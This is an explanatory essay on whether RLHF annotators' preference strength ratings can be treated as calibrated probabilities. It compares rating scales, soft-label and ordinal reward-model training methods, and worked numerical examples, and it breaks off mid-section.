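# Can human preference strength ratings be read as calibrated probabilities?

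## What annotators are asked, and which probability a rating might express

Companies train large language models, the systems behind chatbots, in stages. A model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of writing. Later, the company shows people, called annotators or labelers, two responses to the same prompt, asks which is better, and uses their answers to train the model to give the kind of response people prefer. This later stage is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

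Many companies ask annotators which response is better and by how much. To say how much, the annotator picks a phrase such as "slightly better" or "much better" from a Likert-type scale, which is a fixed set of ordered options. This answer is a preference strength rating. Some developers then treat the rating as a probability, for example by converting "slightly better" to 65% and "much better" to 95%. Checking such a figure requires knowing what it is the probability of, which depends on the question the annotator was answering.

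### From a prompt to a score

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) released a set of comparisons in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, along with NVIDIA's guidelines for its annotators. In one worked example, the user asks for a list of four actions that increase oxygen emission, marked with lower-case letters starting from "d". Response 1 lists planting trees, growing algae, creating green spaces and keeping indoor plants, and marks them correctly. Response 2 uses capital letters and recommends respiration and exercise, which consume oxygen. The answer given is that Response 1 is much better.

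NVIDIA's contractor sent each pair to three to five people. The researchers kept the three ratings closest to each other, averaged them and rounded the result. A pair like this one would probably enter the dataset with a strength of 3, the code for "much better".

The data then go to a reward model, which learns from human judgments to give each response a numerical score. Suppose that partway through training it scores the good list 1.8 and the bad one 0.6. The difference, 1.2, is the reward gap. To connect the gap with a human choice, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

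$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the two scores, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A gap $r_A - r_B$ of 0 gives a 50% probability that an annotator prefers A, a gap of 1 gives 73%, 2 gives 88% and 3 gives 95%. For the oxygen lists, the gap of 1.2 gives 77%. The probability depends only on the gap, so adding 10 to every score wouldn't change any of the probabilities.

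Training compares this probability with the annotator's choice through the cross-entropy loss:

$$L = -\,t \log P(A \succ B) - (1 - t)\log\bigl(1 - P(A \succ B)\bigr)$$

The target $t$ is 1 if the annotator chose A and 0 if the annotator chose B. If the model predicts a 77% probability of A, the loss is 0.26 when the annotator chose A and 1.46 when the annotator chose B. Training adjusts the model to reduce the average loss over thousands of pairs. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained OpenAI's reward model for summaries this way. They described its output as the log odds that labelers would judge a summary to be the better one, and used that output as the reward when training the system that writes the summaries.

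The training procedure therefore already involves a probability, however the ratings are interpreted. If 100 annotators compare the same two responses and 70 choose A, the average loss is lowest when the model predicts exactly 70%, because the slope of the loss with respect to the gap, $P - t$, averages to zero there. Real datasets have only a few labels per pair, often one, so the model has to pool what it learns across similar pairs, but it still estimates how often labels go to A. *RewardBench* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, describes such a model as a classifier that predicts "the human preference probability".

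This calculation ignores the strength of the preference, since "slightly better" and "much better" both give $t = 1$. A developer can include the strength by replacing the plain win with a soft label, which is a target between 0 and 1. With $t = 0.95$ for "much better", the loss on the oxygen pair is lowest at a gap of 2.94, a number set by a single annotator's choice of phrase.

### The wording of the scales

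OpenAI's summarization project, the oldest case here, comes closest to asking for a probability. Labelers compared two summaries of a Reddit post and marked on a nine-point scale "how confident they are" that one was better than the other, but later projects used different questions.

| | OpenAI, 2020 | Meta, Llama 2, 2023 | NVIDIA, HelpSteer2 (2024) and HelpSteer3 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the annotator states | Confidence that one summary is better | Degree of preference for the chosen response | How much better one response is |
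| Options | Nine points | Significantly better; better; slightly better; negligibly better / unsure | Much better, better or slightly better, in either direction; neither response is valid |
| Can the annotator call it even? | Yes | No | No, though both can be invalid |

A labeler who is certain that one summary is slightly better should choose the end of OpenAI's scale, which measures confidence, but "slightly better" on NVIDIA's, which measures magnitude. Meta's scale also measures magnitude, except that its last option combines "negligibly better" and "unsure". An annotator who clearly sees a tiny difference therefore gives the same answer as one who cannot tell whether a large difference exists.

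In NVIDIA's guidelines for HelpSteer2, "slightly better" covers differences that are minor or a matter of personal preference, and the two responses should be equally correct and follow instructions equally well. If everything else ties, the annotator should prefer the shorter response. "Much better" is for significant differences, for instance when one answer is correct and the other is not. For the successor dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), annotators first rate the helpfulness of each response from 1 to 5 and should base the preference strength on the difference: 0 to 1 point for "slightly better", 1 to 2 for "better", and 2 or more for "much better". These definitions contain no percentages and give annotators no reason to think about what other people would choose.

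When two responses are equally good but differ in length, every annotator who follows the tie-break rule should rate the shorter one "slightly better". Annotators would then agree almost completely while using the weakest label on the scale.

Most developers seem to do little with the ratings. Lambert reports in *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF that almost everyone reduces graded comparisons to a chosen and a rejected response before training. NVIDIA is an exception. For HelpSteer3, Wang and colleagues multiply the loss on each pair by its strength and exclude pairs whose ratings average to zero. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues attribute soft labels to Apple's 2024 models and give 95%, 85%, 75% and 65% as an example of the percentages a developer might assign to four levels. They call any such assignment arbitrary and propose learning the boundaries between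 levels from the data. Apple's next report, *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025), describes a preference loss combined with grades for single responses, as in the previous version. *ResponseRank* (2025) instead infers strength from data that annotators produce without being asked for a rating.

### Calibration needs an event

Under the standard test in forecasting, stated probabilities are calibrated if the event happens in a share *p* of all the cases given probability *p*. The table shows two imaginary annotators who attach a percentage to each of 600 choices. Here, the event is that a second person, drawn at random from some group, chooses the same response.

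| Stated probability | Number of choices | Second person agrees: annotator 1 | Second person agrees: annotator 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 200 | 110 (55%) | 104 (52%) |
| 75% | 200 | 150 (75%) | 124 (62%) |
| 95% | 200 | 190 (95%) | 156 (78%) |

Annotator 1 is calibrated and annotator 2 is overconfident. Annotator 2's percentages still put the choices in the right order, since agreement rises with each step. So stronger ratings can go with more agreement even when every percentage is wrong.

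Calibration alone is also easy to achieve. In OpenAI's training data, labelers agreed with each other 72% of the time. A labeler who wrote "72%" next to every choice would have been roughly calibrated about agreement with a colleague, but nobody could have used those ratings to tell which choices a colleague was more likely to agree with.

In the same project, Stiennon and colleagues came close to checking calibration. For each labeler, they looked for the point on the confidence scale above which they expected the labels to match the researchers' own choices 80% of the time on average. Separate cut-offs would have been unnecessary if a 7 from one labeler had meant the same as a 7 from another. The 80% figure is also an average over everything above the cut-off, so it does not give a probability for any single point on the scale. It refers only to agreement with OpenAI's researchers, who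 are a particular and rather small group.

### Four quantities and two poems

The choice of event matters because a rating could express several things. It could express the annotator's confidence that the chosen response is better, the chance that the same annotator would make the same choice a month later with no memory of the first answer, or the fraction of a defined group who would prefer A to B. These are all probabilities or proportions, and an annotator can be calibrated or miscalibrated about each. A rating could also express the size of the quality gap between the responses, which is not a probability because it has no natural maximum and no frequency to compare it with.

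A population share also depends on which population is meant, and the annotators may not be the people who will use the product. In the general-purpose part of HelpSteer3, 57% of the annotators were in the United States and 17% in Britain.

Lambert shows students two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, written by two different chatbots, and asks which is better. One rhymes neatly and ends with an ocean in the fish's heart, while the other is looser and jokes about the fish's three-second memory. There is no correct answer. Imagine that 55% of readers prefer the rhyming poem, 45% prefer the loose one, and almost everyone has a strong preference. Those who like the rhymes find the other poem shapeless, and those who like the joke find the rhymes trite. The table compares this pair with two others, also using invented figures.

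| Pair | One reader's confidence | Same choice next month | Population share | Quality gap, as the reader sees it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two goldfish poems | 95% | 97% | 55% | Large |
| A poem and a copy of it with one misspelling | 99% | 99% | 98% | Tiny |
| A right and a wrong answer to a hard chemistry question, judged by a non-chemist | 60% | 85% | 60% | Large, whichever is right |

A reader of the goldfish poems will write "much better". If the developer converts that to 95%, the figure fairly describes how the reader feels and would serve as a forecast of the reader's next choice, but it is 40 points too high as an estimate for readers in general. For the misspelled copy, the figure is too low, because "slightly better" becomes 65% when practically everyone agrees. Errors from opposed readers may still cancel when many ratings are averaged. The next section discusses the unbiasedness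 condition, which concerns whether they do.

Even the reader's confidence is ambiguous. A person can be 95% sure they prefer the rhyming poem and have no view on whether it is better by a standard other people should accept. OpenAI's wording, confidence that A "is better", doesn't specify which of these two judgments the labeler should report.

In the chemistry question, confidence and magnitude lead to different ratings. On OpenAI's scale, a hesitant annotator should stay near the middle. Under NVIDIA's guidelines, the label is "much better" whenever one answer is correct and the other is not, so the same annotator should choose an answer and give it the strongest label. NVIDIA does encourage annotators to look things up, which will remove some but not all of the doubt.

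### Evidence about a fact, or a sample of opinion

Which of these probabilities a developer should want depends on the annotators' role. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles. Annotators may extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for. They may supply evidence about matters of fact or about what a community thinks. Or they may have a kind of authority, as representatives of the public, to decide how the system should behave.

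The choice of a training target depends mainly on whether there is an answer the annotators are trying to get right. If there is, disagreement is error, and adding annotators should reduce the error. If the aim is to learn what people think, the disagreement is itself the finding. Coyne concludes that a yes-or-no label is usually enough for matters of fact and for the designers' own preferences, where a percentage can mislead, but is inappropriate for community views, which should be measured as a percentage. Under the authority model, the choice depends on fairness, and majority rule is only a starting point.

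The two targets can be far apart. Suppose 100 annotators split 55 to 45 on a question of fact, where both answers were equally likely beforehand and each annotator is right with probability 0.55, independently of the others. The odds in favour of the majority answer are then $(0.55/0.45)^{10}$, or about 7.4 to 1, which is a probability of 88%. With 1,000 annotators and the same 55% split, the exponent is 100 and the majority is almost certainly right. If the question is instead what share of people prefer one goldfish poem to another, the answer is about 55% for both group sizes, and the larger group only makes the estimate more precise. Independence is a generous assumption, since annotators often share misconceptions, but relaxing it does not make the two targets the same.

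OpenAI's summarization work fits the view that there is a single right answer. Stiennon and colleagues defined the task as producing summaries that are good "according to our judgments", and Coyne classes it as extension. The researchers agreed with one another only 73% of the time on one large subset of the data, but about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed. Some of that rise may come from people deferring to colleagues, but it still suggests that much of the original disagreement came from oversight and haste rather than from a lasting division of opinion that a reward model ought to reproduce. In its early work, published in 2022, Anthropic let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. Coyne classes this as evidence, because the company justified it partly by the wisdom of the crowd.

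NVIDIA's processing also treats disagreement as noise. Suppose three annotators rate the goldfish poems and split two to one, each calling their preferred poem "much better". Their ratings are six points apart, which exceeds the limit of two, so the pair is dropped from the dataset. Now suppose five annotators split three to two. The three closest ratings all come from the majority, so their spread is zero and the pair is recorded as a unanimous "much better". For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues report that keeping the closest ratings and dropping the pairs with the widest disagreements raised agreement from 0.489 to 0.843, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. They take this as a sign that removing outliers works. That is sensible for the oxygen lists, but the poems are a matter of taste, and there it removes the preference of the 45% minority.

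The guidelines place differences in correctness at one end of the scale and differences in personal preference at the other, so the same dataset contains both kinds of pair under the same labels. The ratings therefore can't all express the probability of the same event. Coyne recommends splitting annotation into separate dimensions and designing the data collection for each, so that the developer would at least know which probability to check.

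Developers and researchers have read existing preference strength labels in three ways. On the probability reading, each label is the probability that the chosen response is the preferred one, and the developer uses it as a soft label. On the ordered-category reading, "much better" means only a stronger preference than "better", and the developer fits thresholds on the reward gap at which annotators move from one label to the next. On the magnitude reading, the label is a measure of the quality gap, so a stronger label should produce a larger difference in scores. To get that difference, a developer may add a margin to the loss or give the pair more weight.

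## The case for reading ratings as probabilities

Suppose 55% of readers rate a rhyming goldfish poem "much better" than the alternative, and the other 45% rate the alternative "much better". If a developer converts "much better" to 0.95, the poem gets labels of 0.95 from the first group and 0.05 from the second. Each label is far from 0.55, the share of readers who prefer the poem, but the average label is very close to it, at 0.55 × 0.95 + 0.45 × 0.05 = 0.545.

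The best argument for the probability reading relies on annotators' errors cancelling out. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the labels for each pair are right on average, which doesn't require any single annotator to be calibrated.

### The unbiasedness condition

Liu and colleagues give each rating a number $Z$ between 0 and 1. A 1 stands for a clear preference for A, a 0 for a clear preference for B, and 0.5 for a tie. The scale can have any number of steps in between. The unbiasedness condition is that for every prompt $x$ and every pair of responses,

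$$\mathbb{E}[Z \mid x, A, B] = P(A \succ B \mid x)$$

The left side is the average label over all the annotators who might have rated the pair. The right side is the population share, which the Bradley–Terry model sets equal to $\sigma(r_A - r_B)$. If the scale has only the points 0 and 1, the average label is the fraction of annotators who chose A. In that case, the condition requires no assumptions beyond those developers already make when they train on wins and losses.

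In one of their examples, 80% of people prefer A and the scale has three points: 0, 0.5 and 1. The condition holds if 40% of the labels are 0.5 and 60% are 1, because 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.8. Nobody chooses B, although 20% of people prefer it. Other mixtures also work, such as 10% at 0, 20% at 0.5 and 70% at 1, because the condition restricts only the average.

Liu and colleagues train the reward model with $Z$ as the target in the cross-entropy loss. If $\Delta$ is the reward gap, the slope of the loss with respect to $\Delta$ is $\sigma(\Delta) - Z$. Over many labels for the same pair, this slope averages to zero when $\sigma(\Delta)$ equals the mean label, so only the mean has to be right. In the three-point example, the reward model would learn from labels of 0.5 and 1 to predict 80%, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1.39.

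Liu and colleagues justify the condition by the wisdom of the crowd, the idea that the average of many people's guesses tends to be more accurate than a typical guess. That works when people err in different directions, but not for the poem and its misspelled copy, where 98% of readers prefer the original but call it only "slightly better". If that label counts as 0.65, the average is about 0.64, and the loss is lowest at a gap of 0.59 rather than the 3.89 that corresponds to the true share. Collecting more ratings wouldn't help, because nearly everyone errs in the same direction.

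Averaging strength ratings can also distort the population share. If annotators report their own preferences, plain votes already average to that share, and replacing each vote with a milder number pulls the average toward 0.5. Suppose 80% prefer A, 20% prefer B, and everyone chooses a label worth 0.85 for their favourite. The average is 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.15, or 0.71. The goldfish poems example avoids this problem only because the split is nearly even and the labels are nearly 0 and 1. In general, the average matches the population share if the majority feels more strongly than the minority by just the right amount, or if annotators estimate what the group would choose instead of reporting their own taste.

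### Why finer labels should help

If the condition holds, extra points on the scale are valuable. The table continues the example of a pair with a population share of 0.8. In each row, annotators use only the two points nearest to 0.8, in the proportions that make the average 0.8. The last column gives the number of independent labels needed to reduce the standard error of the average to 0.05.

| Points on the scale | Labels | Variance of one label | Labels needed |
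|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | 20% at 0, 80% at 1 | 0.16 | 64 |
| 0, 0.5, 1 | 40% at 0.5, 60% at 1 | 0.06 | 24 |
| 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 | 80% at 0.75, 20% at 1 | 0.01 | 4 |

Each coarser scale is the finer one with added noise. Tossing a coin for each 0.75 in the five-point labels, and changing it to 0.5 or 1, turns half of the 80% into 0.5 and half into 1. This gives exactly the three-point row. Tossing again for each 0.5, and changing it to 0 or 1, gives the two-point row. The coin tosses don't change the average and contain no information about the responses.

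Liu and colleagues prove a version of this for reward models, showing that finer labels lower the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of models could fit random noise. Rademacher complexity appears in upper bounds on the difference between a model's loss on its training data and its loss on new data. The proof depends on the loss being linear in the label, which means that averaging the coarse-label loss over the tosses gives the fine-label loss. Only a model chosen using the results of the tosses can fit some of their noise, so the complexity with fine labels is at most as large as with coarse labels.

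The theorem assumes that labels are unbiased at both levels of detail, so it doesn't cover finer labels that are wrong on average. Biased labels can still help when a dataset is small. Suppose the share is 0.7 and a developer can use either single votes or a label that is always 0.75. A single vote is unbiased but has an expected squared error of 0.21, compared with 0.0025 for the fixed label. The average of the votes has a lower expected error than the fixed label only when there are more than 84 votes. A reward model pools similar pairs, so a similar trade-off applies even when each pair has one label. The benefit of a consistent but biased label therefore shrinks as a company collects more data.

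### Apple's four numbers

*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) defines soft labels as estimates of the true preference probability, and gives averaging several sampled votes as one way to get them. For example, if seven of ten people choose A, the label is 0.7. Apple's labels do not come from counting votes in this way.

Apple's 2024 report, *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models*, confirms the percentages that Afsharrad and colleagues use as their example. Annotators chose a response and one of four levels, and the company trained its reward model with the targets in the second column below. Setting the slope of the loss to zero gives the gap at which the loss for a label $z$ is lowest:

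$$\Delta = \ln\frac{z}{1-z}$$

| Rating | Apple's target | Reward gap | Target if 5 points lower | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligibly better | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Slightly better | 0.75 | 1.10 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Better | 0.85 | 1.73 | 0.80 | 1.39 |
| Significantly better | 0.95 | 2.94 | 0.90 | 2.20 |

The targets rise in equal steps of 10 points, but the corresponding reward gaps grow by unequal amounts. Moving from "negligibly better" to "slightly better" adds 0.48 to the gap, and moving from "better" to "significantly better" adds 1.21. A developer who chose evenly spaced percentages because they looked neutral would still be training the reward model to treat the top step as two and a half times the size of the bottom one.

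Apple calls the target a "hyperparameter", a setting that developers choose rather than learn from the data. Its report explains that the predicted probability should be higher when the preference is stronger. The lower targets in the table would satisfy that equally well, and they would shrink the gap for "significantly better" by a quarter. In describing the loss, Apple gives no data on how often people agree at each level and doesn't describe the four numbers as population shares.

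Apple reports that soft labels worked better than Meta's approach for Llama 2, which subtracts a margin from the reward gap, but gives no figures for the comparison. Apple also trained its reward model on annotators' separate grades of each response for instruction-following, verbosity, truthfulness and harmlessness, and found that this improved accuracy too.

Afsharrad and colleagues object that soft labels come with no model of how people choose a rating. The unbiasedness condition partly answers this objection by stating what must be true of the labels for the method to recover the right probabilities. However, it does not describe how a person arrives at "slightly better", and it gives no reason to think that 0.75 makes the average correct.

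### From a score difference to a probability

Kim, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Margin Matching Preference Optimization*, use a formula instead of a list of numbers. They start from the size of a quality difference, $m$, and set the target probability to

$$z = \sigma(\gamma m)$$

The factor $\gamma$ controls how quickly the probability rises with the quality difference $m$. At $\gamma = 0$ every target is 50%, and with a very large $\gamma$ every target is close to 0% or 100%. The loss for a pair is lowest when the reward gap equals $\gamma m$, so doubling the quality difference doubles the gap that minimizes the loss.

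Kim and colleagues mention Likert-type ratings from people as a possible source of $m$, but their experiments use one dataset with scores from 1 to 10 that the language model GPT-4 gave to each response, and another with scores based on Reddit votes. They tuned $\gamma$ on validation accuracy with the GPT-4 scores. For direct training of the chatbot, they settled on 2.2 for a model with 2 billion parameters, which means that a one-point difference between two GPT-4 scores stands for a 90% preference. The same difference stands for a 75% preference in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, where they used 1.1, and 62% in reward models, where they used 0.5.

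The share of people who prefer one response to another can't depend on which model a developer is about to train. So $\gamma$ is better understood as a training setting that happens to produce numbers between 0 and 1. A developer would need to check those numbers against human choices before calling them probabilities of human preference.

The results suggest that differences between pairs carry useful information. Kim and colleagues compared their method with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a chatbot on preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO normally treats every choice as certain. They scored the chatbots on MT-Bench, a set of conversations that GPT-4 grades from 1 to 10.

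| Training method, 7-billion-parameter model | GPT-4 scores | Reddit votes |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 6.84 | 6.84 |
| DPO | 7.40 | 6.49 |
| DPO with the same softening for every pair | 7.12 | not reported |
| Margin Matching Preference Optimization | 7.53 | 7.23 |

Softening every label by the same amount made the chatbot worse than ordinary DPO, so the gain doesn't come simply from avoiding targets of 1. The advantage on GPT-4 scores is small, and Kim and colleagues picked the training checkpoints that did best on MT-Bench itself, which makes small differences hard to interpret. The advantage on Reddit votes is larger. In one example, two answers to a question about the *Terminator* films had scores of 142 and 140. The DPO model was 96% confident in the higher-scoring answer, while the model trained with graded targets was 69% confident.

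Kim and colleagues also checked calibration, on a part of RewardBench that includes human choices from Anthropic's and OpenAI's datasets. The model trained with graded targets predicted probabilities much closer to the observed frequencies than the DPO model did. This is evidence that graded targets can improve a trained model's probabilities. It doesn't show that any particular target was correct, and none of the targets came from a person's strength rating.

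The method also treats a small quality difference as a sign of low confidence, and the misspelled poem is a counterexample. Kim and colleagues suggest estimating the difference from how dissimilar the two texts are. A poem and a copy with one wrong letter are almost identical, so this estimate would put the target near 50%, even though 98% of readers agree on which is better.

### An experiment without annotators

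Liu and colleagues simulated their graded labels with an existing 27-billion-parameter reward model from the Skywork series, so their experiments don't test whether human ratings meet the unbiasedness condition. They divided the difference between the model's two scores by a temperature of 20/3, or about 6.7, before applying the logistic function. A difference of 10 then corresponds to a probability of 82%, compared with more than 99.99% without the division.

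Reward models learned better from finer labels than from coarser ones, both on data like the training data and on other kinds of data. Including some ties also helped, although developers often throw ties away. These results agree with the theorem. We would also expect them whenever a student gets more detailed information about a teacher's opinion, and Liu and colleagues themselves connect their theory to knowledge distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs.

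The simulation can't show whether people's ratings average out to population shares, because the probabilities and the labels both come from the Skywork model. It contains no annotators who find a tiny flaw obvious or who rarely use "much better". A direct test would compare the average of many plain votes with the average of many graded ratings for the same pairs.

Other studies have trained on real ratings without making that comparison. Apple used human judgments. Afsharrad and colleagues trained soft-label models on NVIDIA's human ratings and compared them with ordinal regression. Higher benchmark accuracy is a reason to use a method, but it isn't evidence for the condition, because a reward model can rank responses correctly even when its probabilities are badly wrong.

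### An honest annotator and a short scale

Even an ideal annotator can break the condition. An annotator who knows that exactly 80% of people prefer A, but must answer 0, 0.5 or 1, would honestly choose 1 because it is the nearest point. Asking again, or asking other equally well-informed annotators, would produce the same answer. The average label would then be 1 instead of 0.8, and no finite reward gap would minimize the loss.

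The 40:60 mixture in the example from Liu and colleagues would require some annotators to say "tie" when they know that "A is better" is closer to the truth. Annotators who don't know the share can produce such a mixture by accident. Suppose their estimates of the share are normally distributed around 0.8, and each annotator picks the nearest point on the scale. Those with estimates between 0.25 and 0.75 will then report a tie.

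| Typical error of an estimate (standard deviation) | Labels at 1 | Average label |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1.00 |
| 5 points | 84% | 0.92 |
| 10 points | 69% | 0.85 |
| 20 points | 60% | 0.80 |

The condition holds almost exactly when the typical error is 20 points, and it fails by more as annotators improve. Engineers use the same effect when they add noise to a signal before rounding it, but they choose the amount of noise. A company that trains its annotators better, or gives them more time, would unknowingly move to a higher row of the table, where the condition fails by more.

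Longer scales reduce the problem. On a five-point scale, the annotator who knows the share is 0.8 reports 0.75, which corresponds to a gap of 1.10 instead of 1.39. Apple's four levels are even closer together, and rounding to them changes shares between 0.60 and 1 by at most 5 percentage points. Near 1, though, an error of about that size changes the gap a lot. A share of 0.99 rounds to 0.95, which reduces the gap from 4.60 to 2.94.

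### When two small steps make a large one

The Bradley–Terry model also constrains how the labels for different pairs relate. Suppose A is slightly better than B, B is slightly better than C, and "slightly better" means a probability of 0.75. Both pairs then have odds of 3 to 1 and a gap of 1.10. Gaps add up, so the gap between A and C must be 2.20, which means odds of 9 to 1 and a probability of 0.90.

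Annotators don't have to follow this rule. Someone who rates A "slightly better" than B and B "slightly better" than C may well call A "slightly better" than C too, or just "better". With Apple's numbers, those labels count as 0.75 and 0.85, while the rule requires 0.90. Annotators could still average 0.90 if half said "better" and half said "significantly better". But two steps of "better" imply 0.97, which is above the highest label's 0.95.

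A reward model trained on incompatible targets cannot fit them all. If a developer assigns labels of 0.75 for A over B, 0.75 for B over C and 0.85 for A over C, with equal weight on each pair, the loss is lowest when the model predicts about 0.73, 0.73 and 0.87, none of which matches the assigned label.

The fault may lie with the Bradley–Terry model rather than the labels. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) points out that the model was designed for games between players, and that it remains unclear why it should turn comparisons of text into reward values. The shares of a real population that prefer one response to another can also violate the model. If one third of people rank three responses A, B, C, another third B, C, A and the rest C, A, B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds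 prefer C to A. The model gives each response a single score, and no set of scores can reproduce those shares.

Plain votes have the same problem, so it is not a reason to prefer them, but it does limit what soft labels can achieve. If the true shares don't fit the Bradley–Terry model, the reward model cannot match all the labels at once, even when they are perfectly calibrated. If the shares do fit, the developer needs numbers that also fit, and evenly spaced percentages don't account for this.

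### Telling annotators what the words mean

Liu and colleagues suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of the population would prefer the response. This ties the label to a definite event, which none of the scales in use at OpenAI, Meta or NVIDIA does, but it also asks annotators to judge how many people would prefer a response instead of how much better it is. A comparison with the misspelled copy should then get the strongest label, because almost everyone would reject the copy. An annotator who loves the rhyming goldfish poem but knows that tastes differ should report something close to a tie.

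The instruction would also change the annotator's job to supplying, in Coyne's terms, evidence about a community, which the developer would have to name. Ratings would no longer record the size of the difference, so a wrong chemistry answer and a misspelled word could get the same label. A company that wants its system to avoid the wrong answer more strongly than the misspelling would need to ask annotators about that separately.

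People would also have to guess others' preferences accurately. Suppose they assume that most others share their taste, and each reports 75% for their own favourite. On a pair that splits 80 to 20, the average label is 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25, or 0.65. Defining the labels this way then makes them less accurate than plain votes, which would average 0.8.

A definition doesn't remove the rounding problem either. An annotator who believes the share is 80% will still pick the 75% label every time. To satisfy the condition, the annotator would have to choose 75% in four cases out of five and 100% in the fifth, which would be a strange thing to ask. Letting people type in a percentage would be simpler and would make the words unnecessary.

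Even if people follow numerical definitions when given them, a new instruction can't change existing ratings. NVIDIA's annotators worked from guidelines that reserve "slightly better" for minor differences and matters of taste, so a developer who converts those labels to 75% is applying a definition the annotators never saw.

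## The case for reading ratings as ordered categories

A developer who reads ratings as ordered categories doesn't have to decide what percentage "slightly better" stands for. The label means only that the difference the annotator felt lay between two thresholds. Training estimates these thresholds and the rewards together from the data.

### Order without equal steps

In 1946 the psychologist S. S. Stevens distinguished ordinal scales, which only give an order, from interval scales, which also have equal steps. Finishing places in a race are ordinal, since the winner may finish a second ahead of the runner-up, and the runner-up a minute ahead of third place. Degrees Celsius form an interval scale. An average depends on the size of the steps, so Stevens argued that ordinal data strictly shouldn't be averaged, though he conceded that averaging them often gives useful results.

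Different numerical codings can preserve the order of the labels "slightly better", "better" and "much better" but disagree about which pair has the stronger average preference. Suppose two annotators both rate one pair "better", and another pair gets one "slightly better" and one "much better". If the labels count as 1, 2 and 3, both pairs average 2. If they count as 1, 2 and 5, the second pair has the higher average, and if they count as 1, 4 and 5, the first pair does.

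Researchers still disagree about how much this matters for Likert-type answers. Those who defend averaging say that sensible codings usually lead to the same conclusions, and there is some support for this from paired comparisons. Agresti (1992), in *Analysis of Ordinal Paired Comparison Data*, discusses a 1952 method that codes the ratings as numbers and averages them. For any given coding, the method ranks the items in the same order as one of Agresti's own models for ordered categories. But a ranking isn't enough for a reward model, because its probabilities depend on the size of the gaps between items.

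### Typewriter ribbons and a claim to be first

Statisticians developed models for graded comparisons long before chatbots. Gerhard Tutz extended the Bradley–Terry model to ordered strengths of preference in *Bradley-Terry-Luce models with an ordered response* (1986). Agresti fitted such a model to 1958 data in which 30 secretaries compared five brands of typewriter ribbon in pairs on a seven-point scale.

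The model fitted well, with thresholds at 0.37, 0.83 and 2.40 on either side of zero. A secretary who felt a difference smaller than 0.37 reported no preference. Differences from 0.37 to 0.83 counted as mild, those from 0.83 to 2.40 as moderate, and anything larger as strong. The moderate band is more than three times as wide as the mild band, which coding the ratings as 1, 2 and 3 would have hidden.

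*Models for Paired Comparison Data* (Cattelan, 2012) reviews a family of such models, and by 2014 researchers could fit them with a free software package, *ordBTL* (RDocumentation, 2014), which includes the ribbon data. Afsharrad and colleagues nevertheless describe their 2026 method as the "first principled mathematical framework" for using Likert-scale preferences in reward model training. Their main formula is the one Agresti used, with the reward gap in place of the difference between two ribbons. They cite work on ordinal regression from 1980 but neither Tutz nor Agresti. Liu and colleagues had already published their framework for graded labels, based on the unbiasedness condition.

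The claim is fair only in a narrow sense. Agresti estimated one number for each of five ribbons, whereas Afsharrad and colleagues estimate thresholds while training a neural network that must score unrated responses.

### From a reward gap to a rating

The method is called ordered logit. It assumes that the difference an annotator feels equals the reward gap $\Delta$ plus random noise, which covers variation between people and from one day to the next. The noise follows the logistic distribution, so the felt difference falls below a threshold $\zeta$ with probability $\sigma(\zeta - \Delta)$. The probability of a rating whose band runs from $a$ to $b$ is therefore

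$$P(\text{rating}) = \sigma(b - \Delta) - \sigma(a - \Delta)$$

A seven-level scale has six thresholds. In the symmetric version, the three for preferring B are the negatives of the three for preferring A. Suppose the thresholds for preferring A are 0.5, 1.5 and 3, and the reward gap in favour of A is 1.

| Rating | Felt difference | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A much better | Above 3 | 1 − σ(2) | 12% |
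| A better | 1.5 to 3 | σ(2) − σ(0.5) | 26% |
| A slightly better | 0.5 to 1.5 | σ(0.5) − σ(−0.5) | 24% |
| Tie | −0.5 to 0.5 | σ(−0.5) − σ(−1.5) | 20% |
| B better, to any degree | Below −0.5 | σ(−1.5) | 18% |

If annotators had to choose A or B, with no ties or grades, the single threshold would lie at zero and they would choose A with probability σ(1), or 73%. This is the Bradley–Terry model, a special case of ordered logit.

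Training minimizes the negative log probability of the annotator's label. For "slightly better", this loss is lowest at a gap of 1, the middle of the band. If the current gap is 3 in favor of A, a "slightly better" label for A reduces the gap, even though the annotator and the reward model both prefer A. A label that recorded only that A won would increase the gap further. A "much better" label for A always increases the gap, but by less and less once the gap passes 3.

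Afsharrad and colleagues also test a version with separate thresholds for each direction, and an "all-threshold" loss that sums the penalties for being on the wrong side of each threshold without assuming probabilities. The symmetric version usually does best, which makes sense if the order of the responses is arbitrary.

The thresholds depend partly on how the model is trained, as well as on the data. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if every gap in the training set already lies in the right band, multiplying all the rewards and thresholds by the same factor above 1 lowers the loss, so the loss has no minimum. In their experiments the thresholds kept growing. They fixed this with a penalty on large thresholds, whose strength they tuned for each model and dataset. With the same labels, a stronger penalty gave slightly smaller rewards. Smaller reward gaps move σ(Δ) closer to 50%, so σ(Δ)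 depends partly on the penalty's strength.

### The same words in two datasets

Ordered logit gives the probability of a label when the gap is known. The probability reading needs the reverse, the probability of agreement when the label is known. Bayes' rule connects the two:

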